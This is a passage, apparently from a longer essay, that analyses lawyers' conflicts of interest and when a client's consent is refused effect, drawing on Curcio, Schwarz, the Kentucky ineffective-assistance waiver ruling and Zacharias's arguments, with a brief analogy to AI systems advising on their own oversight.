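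The objection does not show that defendants should always make the final decision. Some conflicts are real even when the prosecutor benefits from raising them, and a defendant who wants to keep his lawyer has little reason to raise them.

### Curcio hearings and the "no rational defendant" test

*Wheat* establishes that a judge may refuse a waiver, but leaves open when the judge must refuse one. The Second Circuit has a test for this. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Levy* (1994), Judge Jon Newman set out what a trial judge has to do on learning that a defence lawyer may have a conflict:

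1. **Investigate.** The judge finds out what the lawyer's other interests are and decides whether the conflict is actual, potential or not genuine at all. It is actual if the interests of lawyer and client diverge on an important question of fact or law, or on what to do in the case. If the judge ignores a possible conflict entirely, the appeals court must reverse a conviction.
2. **Disqualify the lawyer if the conflict is severe.** A conflict is severe if "no rational defendant would knowingly and intelligently desire" that lawyer. The judge must then remove the lawyer, whatever the defendant wants.
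3. **Otherwise, ask the defendant.** If a rational defendant could still want the lawyer, the judge questions the defendant in court. This is the Curcio hearing, and it takes its name from Kearse's case.

At the hearing, the judge explains the dangers of the particular conflict. He then asks questions that invite the defendant to answer in his own words, because answering "yes" repeatedly does not show that the defendant understands. The judge must also give the defendant time to think, and encourages him to consult an independent lawyer. Newman warned against leaving this conversation to the lawyer who has the conflict.

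Prosecutors charged two brothers, Francis and Gus Curcio, with making extortionate loans. Both wanted Jacob Zeldes as their lawyer, since he had defended them in criminal cases since 1969. The trial judge questioned them about sharing a lawyer for less than an hour, while a grand jury that was hearing from Gus about a murder broke for lunch. He rejected their waivers and disqualified Zeldes. The Second Circuit sent the case back for the brothers to be questioned again because they had not had a proper chance to make an informed choice.

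On the second attempt the judge questioned the brothers on a Friday, gave them the weekend to take advice, and saw them separately on the Monday. Gus had consulted another lawyer. Francis had not, because he wanted Zeldes and saw no need. Asked what conflicts Zeldes might face, Francis answered, "I don't see no conflicts." After talking to Zeldes in a break, he mentioned witnesses who might help one brother and not the other, a plea bargain for only one of them, and the fact that he had a criminal record and Gus did not. The judge concluded that Francis meant to waive the conflict but did not understand it. Later in 1982 the Second Circuit reversed that decision too. A defendant may understand what he is giving up even if he explains it awkwardly, and a judge who insists on a fluent answer risks testing his education rather than his understanding.

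In Levy's case, no judge held a hearing. Chaim Levy's lawyer, Ivan Fisher, had also represented Levy's nephew Eliahu, whom Levy had good reason to blame for the heroin sales at issue. Prosecutors raised this conflict and three others, some of which arose from Fisher's own legal troubles. The case passed from judge to judge, and Fisher falsely told one of them that Levy had waived some of the conflicts in open court. None of the judges asked Levy about them. The Second Circuit reversed the conviction because conflicts had kept Fisher from blaming Eliahu and Levy had never validly waived them. It therefore did not have to decide whether he could have waived them.

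A hearing can also fail because the judge leaves something out. In 2019 the Second Circuit ordered a new trial for Roderick Arrington, a defendant in a murder and racketeering case, because the trial judge had not made sure that he understood all the possible consequences of his lawyer's conflict, including the disadvantages of the separate trial that the lawyer had proposed. *Waivable Conflict Not Validly Waived, Leads To Remand for New Trial*, a commentary by the law firm Patterson Belknap, indicates in its title that Arrington could have waived the conflict if someone had explained it properly.

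The Second Circuit's "no rational defendant" test resembles the ABA's old "disinterested lawyer" test, because both depend on whether the client's choice makes sense. But the Second Circuit's test leaves the client more freedom, because a rational person could still make many choices that a disinterested lawyer might advise against. For instance, a client might keep a lawyer out of trust because that lawyer has defended the family for thirteen years.

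### *United States v. Schwarz*

In *United States v. Schwarz* (2002), the Second Circuit applied the test and overturned a waiver that a trial judge had taken with great care. In August 1997, New York police officers arrested Abner Louima, and one of them, Justin Volpe, sexually assaulted him in the bathroom of a Brooklyn police station. Louima said a second officer had taken part, and prosecutors charged Charles Schwarz as that officer.

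In 1998, Schwarz's lawyer, Stephen Worth, helped found a firm that then signed a two-year, $10 million contract to represent members of the police officers' union. The union could cancel on thirty days' notice, and the contract held back part of the money to make sure the firm kept the union satisfied. Louima sued the union, alleging that it had joined a conspiracy to injure him and cover up the assault.

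This gave Worth a reason to avoid one of Schwarz's best defences. Schwarz could have argued that Louima had confused him with Thomas Wiese, an officer who looked like Schwarz and had admitted walking Louima towards the bathroom and later going in. But a second officer's involvement would have made Louima's claim of a conspiracy more believable, even if that officer was Wiese. Worth instead told the jury that Volpe had acted alone. Volpe pleaded guilty during the trial, and his lawyer told Worth that Volpe could clear Schwarz. Worth did not call Volpe as a witness, and the jury convicted Schwarz.

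Before the trial, the judge had warned Schwarz that it would be "unrealistic" to expect lawyers with a $10 million contract to be indifferent to the union's welfare. The judge appointed an independent lawyer to advise Schwarz and then held a Curcio hearing. Schwarz explained in his own words that Worth might have "another agenda" and go easy on police witnesses, but said he wanted to keep Worth. The independent lawyer told the judge that Schwarz understood the risks.

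Chief Judge John Walker nevertheless held that the conflict was unwaivable and ordered a new trial. Worth owed a duty to the union as his client and had a large sum of money at stake. Walker saw a "distinct possibility" that Worth would sacrifice Schwarz's interests whenever they conflicted with the union's. No rational defendant in Schwarz's position would have wanted such a lawyer, so Walker did not need to decide whether Schwarz had understood the conflict. If the conflict had been waivable and Schwarz's waiver valid, his conviction would have survived this challenge even though the conflict damaged his defence, because a waiver would be useless if it lapsed as soon as the conflict caused harm.

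Schwarz did want Worth, and nobody suggested that he was irrational. The test makes more sense as a decision by the court about which choices it will honour than as a prediction of what defendants will choose. It is also easier to apply after the trial. Walker knew that Volpe could have cleared Schwarz and that Worth had not called him, while the trial judge had to decide eight months before the trial. But the danger was visible even then, since prosecutors had argued before the trial that nobody could waive a conflict of this kind. On appeal, with a conviction to defend, they argued that Schwarz had waived it.

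### Ten Georgia electors and one lawyer

A similar dispute arose in Georgia in 2023, before prosecutors had charged anyone involved. In December 2020, sixteen people chosen by Donald Trump's campaign had signed a certificate claiming that he had won Georgia's electoral votes, although he had lost the state. Fani Willis, the district attorney of Fulton County, opened a criminal investigation. The lawyer Kimberly Debrow represented eleven of the sixteen, including David Shafer, the chairman of the Georgia Republican Party. In November 2022 a judge ruled that Shafer's role had been too different for him to share a lawyer with the others. Debrow continued to represent the other ten, each of whom consented in writing to the joint representation.

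In April 2023 Willis asked the court to remove Debrow from all ten cases. *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (Gerzhoy and Wynn, 2023) reports Willis's claims that some of the ten had accused another of breaking Georgia law in acts the accusers had no part in, and that some had never heard of the possibility of immunity from prosecution. The court had ordered their lawyers to discuss immunity with them in July 2022, and the lawyers had reported that none of the clients was interested.

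Gerzhoy and Wynn, both practising lawyers, found it hard to see how a lawyer could diligently represent two clients when one accuses the other of a crime. If Willis's account was accurate, the signed consents could not have made the joint representation permissible. Dropping some of the ten clients might not have solved the problem, because Debrow would still have had to keep confidential what they had told her. The motion was still pending when Gerzhoy and Wynn wrote, a week after Willis filed it.

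They also thought Willis was probably seeking plea bargains and evidence against more senior figures, the kind of motive that worried Marshall. But according to Willis, the accusations in this dispute came from Debrow's own clients. Willis's claim about immunity, if true, would have undermined the consents even if the conflict was waivable. An elector who did not know that immunity was possible could not have understood what she might lose by sharing a lawyer with the people she could testify against.

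## Lawyers advising on their own accountability

If Willis was right that some of the Georgia electors had never heard of immunity, those electors may have had a complaint against Debrow. They would have needed advice on whether to pursue it, which she could hardly have given impartially. A lawyer in her position has an own-interest conflict because she is advising a client on whether to hold her responsible. This is the closest parallel in legal ethics to an AI system advising on its own oversight.

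In comment 10 to Rule 1.7, the ABA warns about lawyers whose own conduct is in serious question. The comment does not address whether a client can consent to keep such a lawyer anyway. It also concerns conduct that somebody already has reason to question, so it is less help with a lawyer whom nobody has accused, or with work she has yet to do.

American lawyers have argued over both points since the early 1990s, mostly in a dispute about plea agreements. Some prosecutors would accept a guilty plea only if the defendant signed an ineffective-assistance waiver, a promise not to claim later that his defence lawyer had represented him badly. That same lawyer advised him on whether to sign.

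### What the defendant gives up

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to an effective lawyer. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who claims his lawyer was ineffective must prove that the lawyer made serious errors and that they probably changed the outcome. Judges give the lawyer considerable benefit of the doubt. B. Scott West (2015), in *United States v. Kentucky Bar Association*, cites research in which defendants raised the claim in nearly half of state post-conviction appeals and succeeded about 8 per cent of the time.

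Federal prosecutors were already asking many defendants who pleaded guilty to give up their direct appeals when some began asking them to give up "collateral attack" as well, meaning any later challenge to the conviction or sentence in a separate proceeding. Defendants usually bring claims against their lawyers in such a proceeding, so a waiver without an exception for those claims covered them too. West, who represented the Kentucky Bar against the government, nevertheless credits the prosecutors with honourable motives. They wanted convictions to be final and wanted to stop answering baseless claims, which take up the time of prosecutors and courts. At first they made unusually good offers in return for the waivers, which later became routine in some places.

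*Waiving the Criminal Justice System*, by Klein, Remis and Elm, investigated how common the waivers were. According to West, it covered 114 standard plea agreements, at least one from each of the 94 federal districts. About two-thirds contained a waiver of collateral attack, but most of those made an exception for claims against the defence lawyer, which left 24.3 per cent of the agreements with a waiver and no exception. The government later gave a higher figure, 35 of its 94 prosecutors' offices, or about 37 per cent, but that is a share of offices rather than of agreements.

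Suppose prosecutors offer a man charged with selling heroin five years in prison if he pleads guilty and signs such a waiver. His lawyer never interviewed a neighbour who could have given him an alibi. After the plea, the lawyer also forgets to tell the sentencing judge that he has no earlier convictions. In most federal courts, he could still argue that he pleaded guilty only because his lawyer had not interviewed the neighbour. If that made his plea invalid, the waiver would be invalid too. He probably could not challenge the lawyer's mistake at sentencing, unless his waiver was vague. The D.C. Circuit (2018) held that a generic promise not to appeal did not cover a claim that a lawyer was ineffective at sentencing.

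Between 1991 and 2005, nearly every federal appeals court upheld waivers of ineffective-assistance claims, as long as the defendant signed knowingly and voluntarily. West points out that none of these courts asked whether a lawyer could properly advise a client to give up claims against that same lawyer.

### The Kentucky Bar's opinion

State bar ethics committees have objected to plea agreements in which the defendant waives the right to claim ineffective assistance of counsel. North Carolina's was the first, in 1993, and others followed. In Kentucky, a practising lawyer asked the state bar association about these waivers, and its governors adopted Ethics Opinion E-435 in November 2012. They held that a defence lawyer may not advise a client about such an agreement. She has a personal interest in nobody challenging her work and in no court finding it inadequate, and they thought this created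 a significant risk to her advice. They also held that a prosecutor may not propose one, because doing so would induce the defence lawyer to break the conduct rules.

By then some federal judges had begun to hesitate over enforcing such waivers. In *Watson v. United States* (2012), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of Midwestern states, avoided deciding whether a waiver was enforceable, partly because neither side had addressed the lawyer's possible conflict. It rejected Watson's claim on the merits.

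E-435 was advisory, but anyone affected by such an opinion in Kentucky can take it directly to the state's highest court. The two chief federal prosecutors in Kentucky did so in April 2013, and in August 2014 the court unanimously ruled against them. In *United States of America v. Kentucky Bar Association*, Chief Justice John Minton (2014) held that E-435 stated Kentucky's rules correctly for both defence lawyers and prosecutors.

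### The government's case and the court's replies

The government argued that in the ordinary case there is no significant risk. Courts presume that lawyers are competent. If nobody has accused a lawyer of poor work by the time of the plea, it reasoned, the mere possibility of a later accusation does not distort her advice. Her duty to fight for her client also counteracts any such distortion. The government complained that E-435 in effect presumed lawyers to be ineffective.

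Minton answered that ethics rules exist to prevent harm. Anyone who says that a lawyer's interest "ordinarily" poses no risk admits that it sometimes does, and a rule may guard against those cases even if they are rare. Even a good lawyer has reasons to avoid a claim, so he did not need to presume that anyone had done bad work. A claim may take unpaid hours to answer, hurt her reputation, bring disciplinary proceedings or cost her money. He cited a Texas lawyer who lost her court-appointed cases, which had brought in about $77,000 a year, after a court found her ineffective.

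The reply is persuasive that an interest exists, but weaker on comment 10. Minton applied the comment here because a lawyer advising on the waiver must at least privately review her own conduct. But the comment is about conduct in *serious question*, and a lawyer can review her work without finding anything seriously wrong with it. The comment fits the lawyer who never spoke to the neighbour much better than one who did everything she should have.

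The government's fallback was to have the defence lawyer judge, case by case, whether she had a conflict. Minton thought she was the wrong person to judge, relying on a 2009 article by the law professor Tigran Eldred about the psychology of conflicts in criminal cases. In the model Eldred describes, people register their own interests automatically, while working out a professional duty takes deliberate thought. When the two conflict, the automatic response often prevails, and people then look for arguments to support a decision they have already made, sincerely believing that they have weighed everything. They also overestimate how ethically they will behave and have behaved. Eldred argues that the danger is greatest in situations that leave room for discretion, which favours a fixed rule.

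The opinion's reasoning here may apply too broadly. The research concerns professional judgement in general, and Minton cited no measurements of the advice lawyers give about these waivers. If the research is reason to disqualify a lawyer from judging her own conflict here, it is also reason to disqualify her in most other own-interest conflicts, yet Rule 1.7(b) lets her rely on her own reasonable belief in those cases.

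The government also pointed to federal case law, and Minton counted ten of the twelve federal appeals courts in its favour. He said these decisions would be persuasive if he were deciding whether a defendant could waive the claim, but he was deciding what lawyers may do. A defendant may be entitled to give up a claim against his lawyer even if that lawyer is unfit to advise him on it. Federal law also did not exempt the prosecutors from the state's answer, because a 1998 statute binds them to the ethics rules of the state where they work.

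The distinction is sound, but it caused a problem for defence lawyers. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they must tell their clients about formal plea offers. If a Kentucky prosecutor offered a deal that included a waiver, the defence lawyer would have a constitutional duty to explain the offer and an ethical duty not to advise on the waiver. Minton admitted that the lawyer could not do both and that the constitutional duty would then override E-435. He avoided the problem because E-435 also bars prosecutors from making such an offer. He reasoned that since defendants have no right to a plea bargain, they have no right to one that includes this waiver.

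The defendant therefore keeps his right to waive, but he can no longer get much in exchange for it. In Kentucky, a man who is happy with his lawyer cannot trade the claim for six months off his sentence, even if he wants to. Minton thought prosecutors lost little, because claims attacking the plea would go ahead despite a waiver, so the waiver mostly added a dispute over which kind of claim the defendant was making. He also noted that such claims rarely succeed. That slightly weakens his own position, because it gives a lawyer less to fear from them, though she still has to spend time answering them.

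### Why the client could not consent

A client whose lawyer has an own-interest conflict can usually get a second opinion. Minton held that this remedy fails here because the conflict is "not local", meaning that it is not limited to the lawyer who has been defending the client. An independent lawyer who advised on the waiver would be helping the client decide whether to plead guilty, and the client could later claim that this advice was ineffective too. The Utah State Bar's *Opinion Number 13-04* (2013) had made the same objection. It described a "daisy chain of conflict lawyers", each judging the one before, a phrase that Minton quoted.

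The argument has a gap, because the independent lawyer gains almost nothing if the client signs the waiver. Like every lawyer who gives advice, she faces a possible claim, but the claim would be that her bad advice led to the plea, and the government had conceded that such claims survive the waiver. Only the first lawyer has a reason to recommend the waiver for her own sake, because it may protect her from complaints about the rest of her work, including the sentencing still to come.

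Minton conceded that the conflict may be weaker than that of a lawyer trying to serve two masters. He was discussing the constitutional right to a lawyer without conflicts, where most of the cases involve lawyers with several clients. The Kentucky rule is therefore stricter than the rule for co-defendants. After a Curcio hearing, two brothers accused of the same crime may share a lawyer whose duties to them conflict, but in Kentucky neither brother could consent to his own lawyer's advice about waiving an ineffective-assistance claim.

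Other states had reached the same result. Minton counted twelve states, including Kentucky, whose ethics bodies had found the waivers unethical, and two, Arizona and Texas, whose ethics bodies had disagreed. According to West, three of the twelve, Tennessee, Vermont and Ohio, relied on an older rule against lawyers limiting their liability for malpractice, so their opinions are no authority on whether a client can consent to the conflict. The Arizona and Texas opinions also carry less weight than they appear to. Minton noted that Arizona's committee had not discussed a conflict of interest at all, and West reads the Texas conflict rule as requiring something closer to an actual limit on the lawyer's work than a risk of one.

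### The Justice Department changes its policy

On 14 October 2014, less than two months after the decision, Deputy Attorney General James Cole told all federal prosecutors to stop seeking waivers of ineffective-assistance claims (*Department Policy on Waivers of Claims of Ineffective Assistance of Counsel*, 2014). They were also not to enforce a waiver already signed if the lawyer's poor work had harmed the defence, or if the claim raised a serious issue that a court ought to decide. They could still seek other waivers of appeal.

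The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Holder Announces New Policy to Enhance Justice Department's Commitment* repeats the department's view that the waivers were legal and ethical, and gives uniformity among its offices as a reason for the change. West suspects that the Kentucky decision played some part but says nobody knows. The department had already changed its policy in part before the ruling. Minton notes that in January 2012 Cole required that plea agreements in fast-track immigration cases not waive claims against the defence lawyer.

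A department policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce. Floyd Harshman tried to use Cole's memorandum to escape an appeal waiver, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *United States v. Floyd Harshman* that the memorandum did not justify setting the waiver aside. The policy also did not bind state prosecutors. In *Justice Department to End Practice of Seeking Waivers of Ineffective Assistance* (2014), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which had argued against the government in Kentucky, urged the states to follow the department's example. The association's ethics committee had concluded in 2012 that defence lawyers could not take part in such agreements.

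### New York refuses a flat ban

Two state bars soon took opposite sides. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 260* (2014) agreed with Kentucky that a client's consent cannot cure the conflict. It reasoned that a defence lawyer cannot be expected to evaluate her own work objectively while the case is ongoing.

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1048* (2015) rejects a flat rule against advising on the waiver, because a lawyer's personal stake is not always strong enough to justify one. If the client has admitted guilt, the charge is minor and the deal is excellent, he is unlikely to attack his lawyer later, and she can advise him. The risk is higher if he faces a long sentence or deportation, and higher still if she has made a serious mistake. A lawyer who knows that the client has a plausible malpractice claim against her may be unable to form a reasonable belief that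 she can advise him properly, in which case he cannot consent to the conflict. Citing comment 10, the opinion adds that she may also be unable to explain the conflict well enough for his consent to be informed.

The committee accepted that lawyers find it hard to be objective about themselves, but replied that they have to assess their own conduct all the time and that no system of case-by-case conflict rules can avoid this. It also argued that Kentucky's reasoning about replacement lawyers counts against a flat, unwaivable rule. Under such a rule, every new lawyer would have to withdraw as soon as she took over, and because defendants need lawyers, a judge might order one to continue despite the conflict. If the conflict depends on the facts, a lawyer who made a mistake can hand the case to one who did not.

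The New York State Bar Association also did not think a lawyer could solve the problem by advising on everything except the waiver. The waiver is part of the offer, which the client has to accept or reject as a whole. A lawyer who explains the sentence and the charges but not the waiver leaves the client without the advice he needs to choose. The committee doubted that limiting the lawyer's work in this way would be reasonable, or that it would satisfy the client's right to effective counsel.

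Under the New York State Bar Association's later *Ethics Opinion 1098* (2016), prosecutors may not demand ineffective-assistance waivers as a routine condition of plea bargains.

### Independent counsel as a condition

A year before the Kentucky decision, the American Bar Association (ABA) proposed a position between a flat ban and New York's approach. *Resolution 113E* (2013) opposes waivers of ineffective-assistance claims, except for past failures that the plea agreement or the court record specifically identifies. The defendant must also have an independent lawyer before giving up such a claim. The ABA also urged judges to reject agreements that do not meet these terms. The resolution is a policy statement, so it does not bind lawyers or courts.

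In the heroin case, the agreement would have to state that the first lawyer never interviewed the neighbour. A second lawyer, with nothing to hide, would then help the defendant weigh the possible alibi against the offer of five years. If he signed, he would know what he was giving up. He could not waive any complaint about the sentencing hearing, because it would not have happened yet. The American Bar Association argued that neither the defendant nor the prosecutor can predict how badly a lawyer will perform. It added that the prosecutor usually does not know how well she has performed so far, since he has not seen her investigation or heard what she told her client.

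The requirement to name the failure also means that a lawyer who conceals her mistake gets no protection from the waiver, because unlisted claims survive. The arrangement therefore depends less on her honesty than New York's, under which she makes the first judgement about her own conflict. However, prosecutors have less certainty, since they cannot close off claims that nobody knows about.

The ABA also objected to broad waivers because, if defendants routinely sign away their claims, judges seldom see what lawyers do during plea bargaining and cannot correct it. By the figures it quoted, guilty pleas account for 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions in the United States. The interest in judicial oversight belongs to later defendants and the public, so independent advice to the person signing would not satisfy it.

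Minton and the Mississippi Bar both cited Resolution 113E as evidence of a consensus against the waivers, but neither adopted the resolution's exception. Mississippi's committee expressly barred agreements that waive past claims, and Minton's reasoning about independent lawyers does not appear to allow such agreements in Kentucky.

### Malpractice claims and business deals

Two other rules about lawyers' own interests rely on independent advice. Rule 1.8(h) of the ABA's Model Rules covers malpractice claims, in which a client seeks money from a lawyer. A lawyer may not make an agreement limiting her liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making it. If the client already has a claim, the lawyer may settle it with him directly only after advising him in writing to see an independent lawyer and giving him a reasonable chance to do so.

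The drafters feared that a lawyer protected in advance from a client's claims may work less carefully. In their comment, which West quotes from Kentucky's version, they also note that many clients cannot judge the value of a claim before a dispute arises, particularly if their only adviser is the lawyer who wants the protection.

The Kentucky bar's governors had relied on this rule as well as on Rule 1.7, and Minton agreed. A client who gives up an ineffective-assistance claim can still sue for malpractice, but in Kentucky he could hardly win without first overturning his conviction, and the waiver takes away the usual way to do that. Minton concluded that a lawyer should not use the waiver to gain indirectly the protection from malpractice suits that she may not seek directly.

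The New York State Bar Association found this unconvincing. The plea agreement is between the defendant and the prosecutor, so the lawyer is not limiting her liability through a contract of her own. A guilty plea also makes a malpractice suit very difficult with or without a waiver. If that were enough to break the rule, no defence lawyer could ever advise a client to plead guilty. The objection seems right about the text of the rule. Kentucky's position also has a mismatch, because its malpractice rule accepts independent representation as a safeguard even for future claims, while Minton rejected it for ineffective-assistance waivers.

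Rule 1.8(a) covers business deals between lawyer and client, such as a lawyer buying her client's land or taking shares in his company. The terms must be fair and reasonable to the client, and the lawyer must disclose them in writing he can understand. She must also advise him in writing to consult an independent lawyer, and she must give him time to do so. He must sign a document consenting to the essential terms and to her role in the deal, including whether she is representing him in it.

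Under Rule 1.8(a), a client can make a business deal with his lawyer without consulting anyone else, but he must have a separate lawyer before he limits future malpractice claims. The extra protection makes sense because the value of a claim for mistakes that have not happened yet is much harder for an outsider to check than the price of a piece of land. Rule 1.8(a) also requires the deal to be fair, so the client's signature cannot make an unfair deal acceptable, however well he understood it.

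### When the lawyer's conduct is already in question

Lawyers who advise on ineffective-assistance waivers usually haven't been accused of a mistake, but the lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Christeson v. Roper* (2015) had plainly made one. Mark Christeson was on death row in Missouri, and his two appointed lawyers filed his federal challenge 117 days late. They first met him more than six weeks after the deadline. The district court dismissed the case without considering his arguments.

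Christeson's best hope was to ask the court to excuse the delay, but that required arguing that his two lawyers had committed serious misconduct. When other lawyers offered to take over, the original pair opposed the idea and called the arguments for excusing the delay "ludicrous". The trial judge kept them on. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that nobody can expect lawyers to make an argument that threatens their own reputation and livelihood. It held that Christeson should have had new lawyers to make the argument. He had not agreed to waive the conflict, so the Court did not have to decide whether he could.

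In *United States v. Fulton* (1993), prosecutors learned during a heroin trial that one of their witnesses was accusing the defendant's own lawyer of involvement in heroin trafficking. The trial judge told Fulton, who chose to keep the lawyer, but the Second Circuit held that his waiver had no effect and ordered a new trial. A lawyer in that position may avoid questions that could lead the witness to say more about him, and may steer the client away from cooperating with prosecutors who would want to hear about the lawyer too. The court concluded that no rational defendant would want a lawyer guided largely by self-preservation.

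In both cases a different lawyer would have removed the conflict. A new lawyer for Christeson would not have been the one who missed the deadline, and a new lawyer for Fulton would have had no accusation to fear. The conflicts were severe, but only particular lawyers had them, and the courts could tell from the facts who they were.

### The rule in England and Wales

Solicitors in England and Wales face a stricter rule on paper. Under paragraph 6.1 of the code of conduct from their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), a solicitor may not act if she has an own-interest conflict or a significant risk of one. The paragraph has no exception for informed consent. The next paragraph, on conflicts between clients, sometimes allows a solicitor to act, with written consent and suitable safeguards, for clients who share a substantially common interest or are competing for the same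 asset.

The SRA thus treats a solicitor's own interest as the more serious of the two kinds of conflict, while Minton suspected that it was the less serious. One argument for the SRA's view is that two clients who share a solicitor can each watch what she does for the other, and may complain if she seems to favour one of them. In an own-interest conflict, the other party is the solicitor herself, who has no reason to point out a conflict that benefits her.

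Paragraph 6.1 still requires someone to judge whether a significant risk exists, and the solicitor is usually the first to do so. An English solicitor who is sure she has done nothing wrong may miss the conflict for the same reasons as an American one. But once she recognises it, she cannot rely on the client's consent to keep acting.

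## Why a client's consent is sometimes refused effect

An English solicitor with an own-interest conflict cannot rely on her client's consent, and neither could Stephen Worth when he defended Charles Schwarz. People may normally take risks that others would avoid, so refusing to give effect to a client's consent needs a justification. Zacharias complained in 1998 that the ABA's rules limited consent without giving reasons for the limits. His essay sets out the reasons for and against them.

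### The case for honouring consent

The case for letting the client decide rests mainly on autonomy. Zacharias thought lawyers used that word in two senses. Some mean that making your own choices is good in itself, so a foolish choice deserves as much respect as a wise one. Others respect a choice only if the client has a sensible reason for it. Zacharias thought California's rule-makers may have valued choice for its own sake, while the ABA and the American Law Institute also expected the choice to be reasonable.

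A sensible client might choose a lawyer with divided loyalties to save money. Each member of a divorcing couple, for example, may save more by sharing a lawyer than they would gain from having their own.

The lawyer with the conflict may also be the best one available. Zacharias imagines a man on trial whose alibi witness does not want to appear in court. The witness's lawyer is the best defence lawyer in town, and she will take the case only if the man agrees that she does not have to call the witness. He could reasonably prefer to have her argue that the prosecution has not proved its case than to have a weaker lawyer present the alibi.

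Other clients want a lawyer they already know and trust, as Francis Curcio did. Some have little choice. When a farmer accuses his neighbour of stealing chickens, the local lawyer may be about to represent the neighbour in another matter, and a lawyer from out of town may cost more than the chickens are worth.

Conflict rules can make lawyers harder to find. Leveque (2021), in *A Clumsy Couple*, cites a survey of Illinois law firms in which a ten-lawyer firm in a small town was losing $100,000 a year to conflicts. She also points out that a firm with two conflicting clients has a reason to drop the poorer one. But these problems come from conflict rules in general, which also cover conflicts that clients could have waived but did not, so they do not show how much harm refusing consent does.

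Zacharias also compared conflict waivers with waivers in other areas of law. In contract and police search cases, courts mostly ask whether a person agreed knowingly or voluntarily, even if agreeing was foolish. When society wants to prevent a bargain regardless of what the parties think, it usually does so openly through a separate rule. For instance, a court may refuse to enforce a gambling promise without pretending that the gambler misunderstood it.

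### Clients who cannot understand the conflict

Courts sometimes refuse to honour a client's consent because they believe the client could not have understood the conflict. In *Kelly v. Greason* (1968), New York's highest court doubted that an unsophisticated client could always grasp a conflict, "however much explained to him".

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A client who has misunderstood the risk has not made a choice about the real risk, so refusing to honour that client's consent is not paternalistic. This reasoning does not apply when a court declares that nobody can understand a certain kind of conflict, because some clients could understand it and they lose the choice too. Zacharias thought that such a court claims to respect autonomy while abandoning it for a whole class of cases.

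Sometimes a client has nobody independent who can consent for it. *Unwaivable Conflicts of Interest* (Mohr, 2024) describes a California appeal, *Forrest v. Baeza* (1997), about a lawyer who represented both a small company and the directors accused of wrongdoing against it. The company's only shareholders were the directors in the dispute. The court reasoned that letting them consent on the company's behalf would make the conflict rule meaningless. The company needed protection from these same people, however well they understood the conflict.

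### Protecting clients from bad choices

A client may also understand a conflict fully and still make a choice that seems likely to harm him. Overriding that choice to protect him is plainly paternalistic.

Zacharias doubted that this could explain the ABA's limits, because they make no exception for a client who reasonably decides that the benefits outweigh the lawyer's shortcomings, as the man with the alibi might. Unless such decisions are always mistaken, he argued, the limits must protect someone besides the client. His argument is weaker against the present rule than against the 1983 version he was discussing, because the present rule requires competent and diligent work, and how much work is reasonable may depend partly on the client's need to save money.

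The legal scholar Nancy Moore had proposed an alternative in 1982, while the ABA was drafting the Model Rules. She objected to letting lawyers overrule their clients' decisions about shared representation. She argued that this would make sense only if rational clients believed that a lawyer's objectivity and legal knowledge always made him the better judge. Often the client knows more about the situation or has a better sense of his own priorities.

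Under Moore's test, the client must be capable of informed and voluntary consent. He must be likely to understand the advantages and disadvantages of the arrangement, and he must be deciding on the basis of them and not because of psychological or economic stress. A client who passes may make a choice that his lawyer thinks unwise.

Zacharias shared many of Moore's concerns but objected that her test requires a psychological inquiry that would be hard to carry out. Gail Klemm, for example, could not afford a lawyer. She might have accepted Catherine Bailey after weighing the advantages and disadvantages, or because poverty left her no alternative. A judge would have to decide which, although the same facts support both explanations. Zacharias also objected that the test is limited to the client, when in some cases other people's interests should prevail.

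### Harm to courts and other people

Rules that protect courts and third parties are not paternalistic, because they are not meant to protect the client from his own choices. The client's consent is also a weaker reason to waive them than to waive rules that protect only him, because he cannot agree to a loss on somebody else's behalf.

Zacharias gives several examples. A client can withdraw consent halfway through a case, and in most American jurisdictions a lawyer needs fresh consent when a potential conflict becomes an actual one. If the lawyer has to leave the case, the delay also burdens the opponent and the court. A lawyer with a conflict may also keep useful evidence out of court. The man who agreed not to call his alibi witness may have made a good bargain, but the jury will decide the case without that testimony.

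Shared representation sometimes hurts the public because it works well for the clients. Suppose several people who took part in a fraud share a lawyer and appear before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges. The lawyer can advise them all to refuse to answer questions, and the investigation may fail. Each client may be better off, so the clients' interests alone would give no reason to forbid the arrangement.

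Zacharias also mentions public confidence, which was one of the Supreme Court's concerns in *Wheat*. If the same lawyer represents both sides, observers may conclude that the trial is unfair, even if the clients had good reasons to consent. This is a weaker ground than delay or lost evidence because it depends on what observers believe, and they may know less than the clients do.

### When the lawyer gains from the waiver

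The lawyer who explains a conflict to the client is usually the one who will lose the work if the client refuses to waive it. She may lose later work too, because clients tend to stay with the lawyer they have. Zacharias thought this self-interest might explain the ABA's limits on waiver better than the client's interests or the court's. He cites *Fairfax Savings v. Weinberg & Green*, a Maryland case about a law firm that had overbilled a client and encouraged the client to waive a conflict in later work, partly to keep the overbilling from becoming public.

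The lawyer need not be dishonest. According to Leveque, most supporters of the ABA's rule worry less about treachery than about lawyers who favour one client without realising it. Such a lawyer would probably understate the risk and believe what she said. She also has some reason to be careful, since a client who gets poor service may leave and tell others. Zacharias mentions this incentive but notes that the existence of conflict rules implies it is not enough.

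A judge who questions the client may not detect the problem. By then the lawyer has had time to convince the client that he needs her, and the client may sincerely repeat her explanation.

Refusing to honour consent for this reason is not paternalistic either, because the doubt is about the lawyer's explanation, not the client's judgement. But this doubt does not obviously justify a ban. An unbiased explanation from another lawyer should fix a biased one, provided the client can afford the advice and the second lawyer does not have the same stake. In the Kentucky case about plea agreements, Minton thought every replacement lawyer would have the same stake.

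### An example with invented numbers

Nadia and Paul run a bakery, and a customer sues them both over food poisoning. Sharing a lawyer would save Nadia $10,000. But her best defence may turn out to be that Paul caused the problem, and a shared lawyer could not argue that for her. In that case, sharing would cost her $60,000 in extra damages.

The shared lawyer tells her that the chance of this is 10 per cent. Her expected loss would then be 10 per cent of $60,000, or $6,000, so sharing seems to leave her $4,000 better off, and she signs the waiver. But the true chance is 25 per cent, so her expected loss is $15,000 and sharing leaves her $5,000 worse off on average. She judged a different risk from the one she faces, so a court that refuses to honour her consent is not overriding her judgement.

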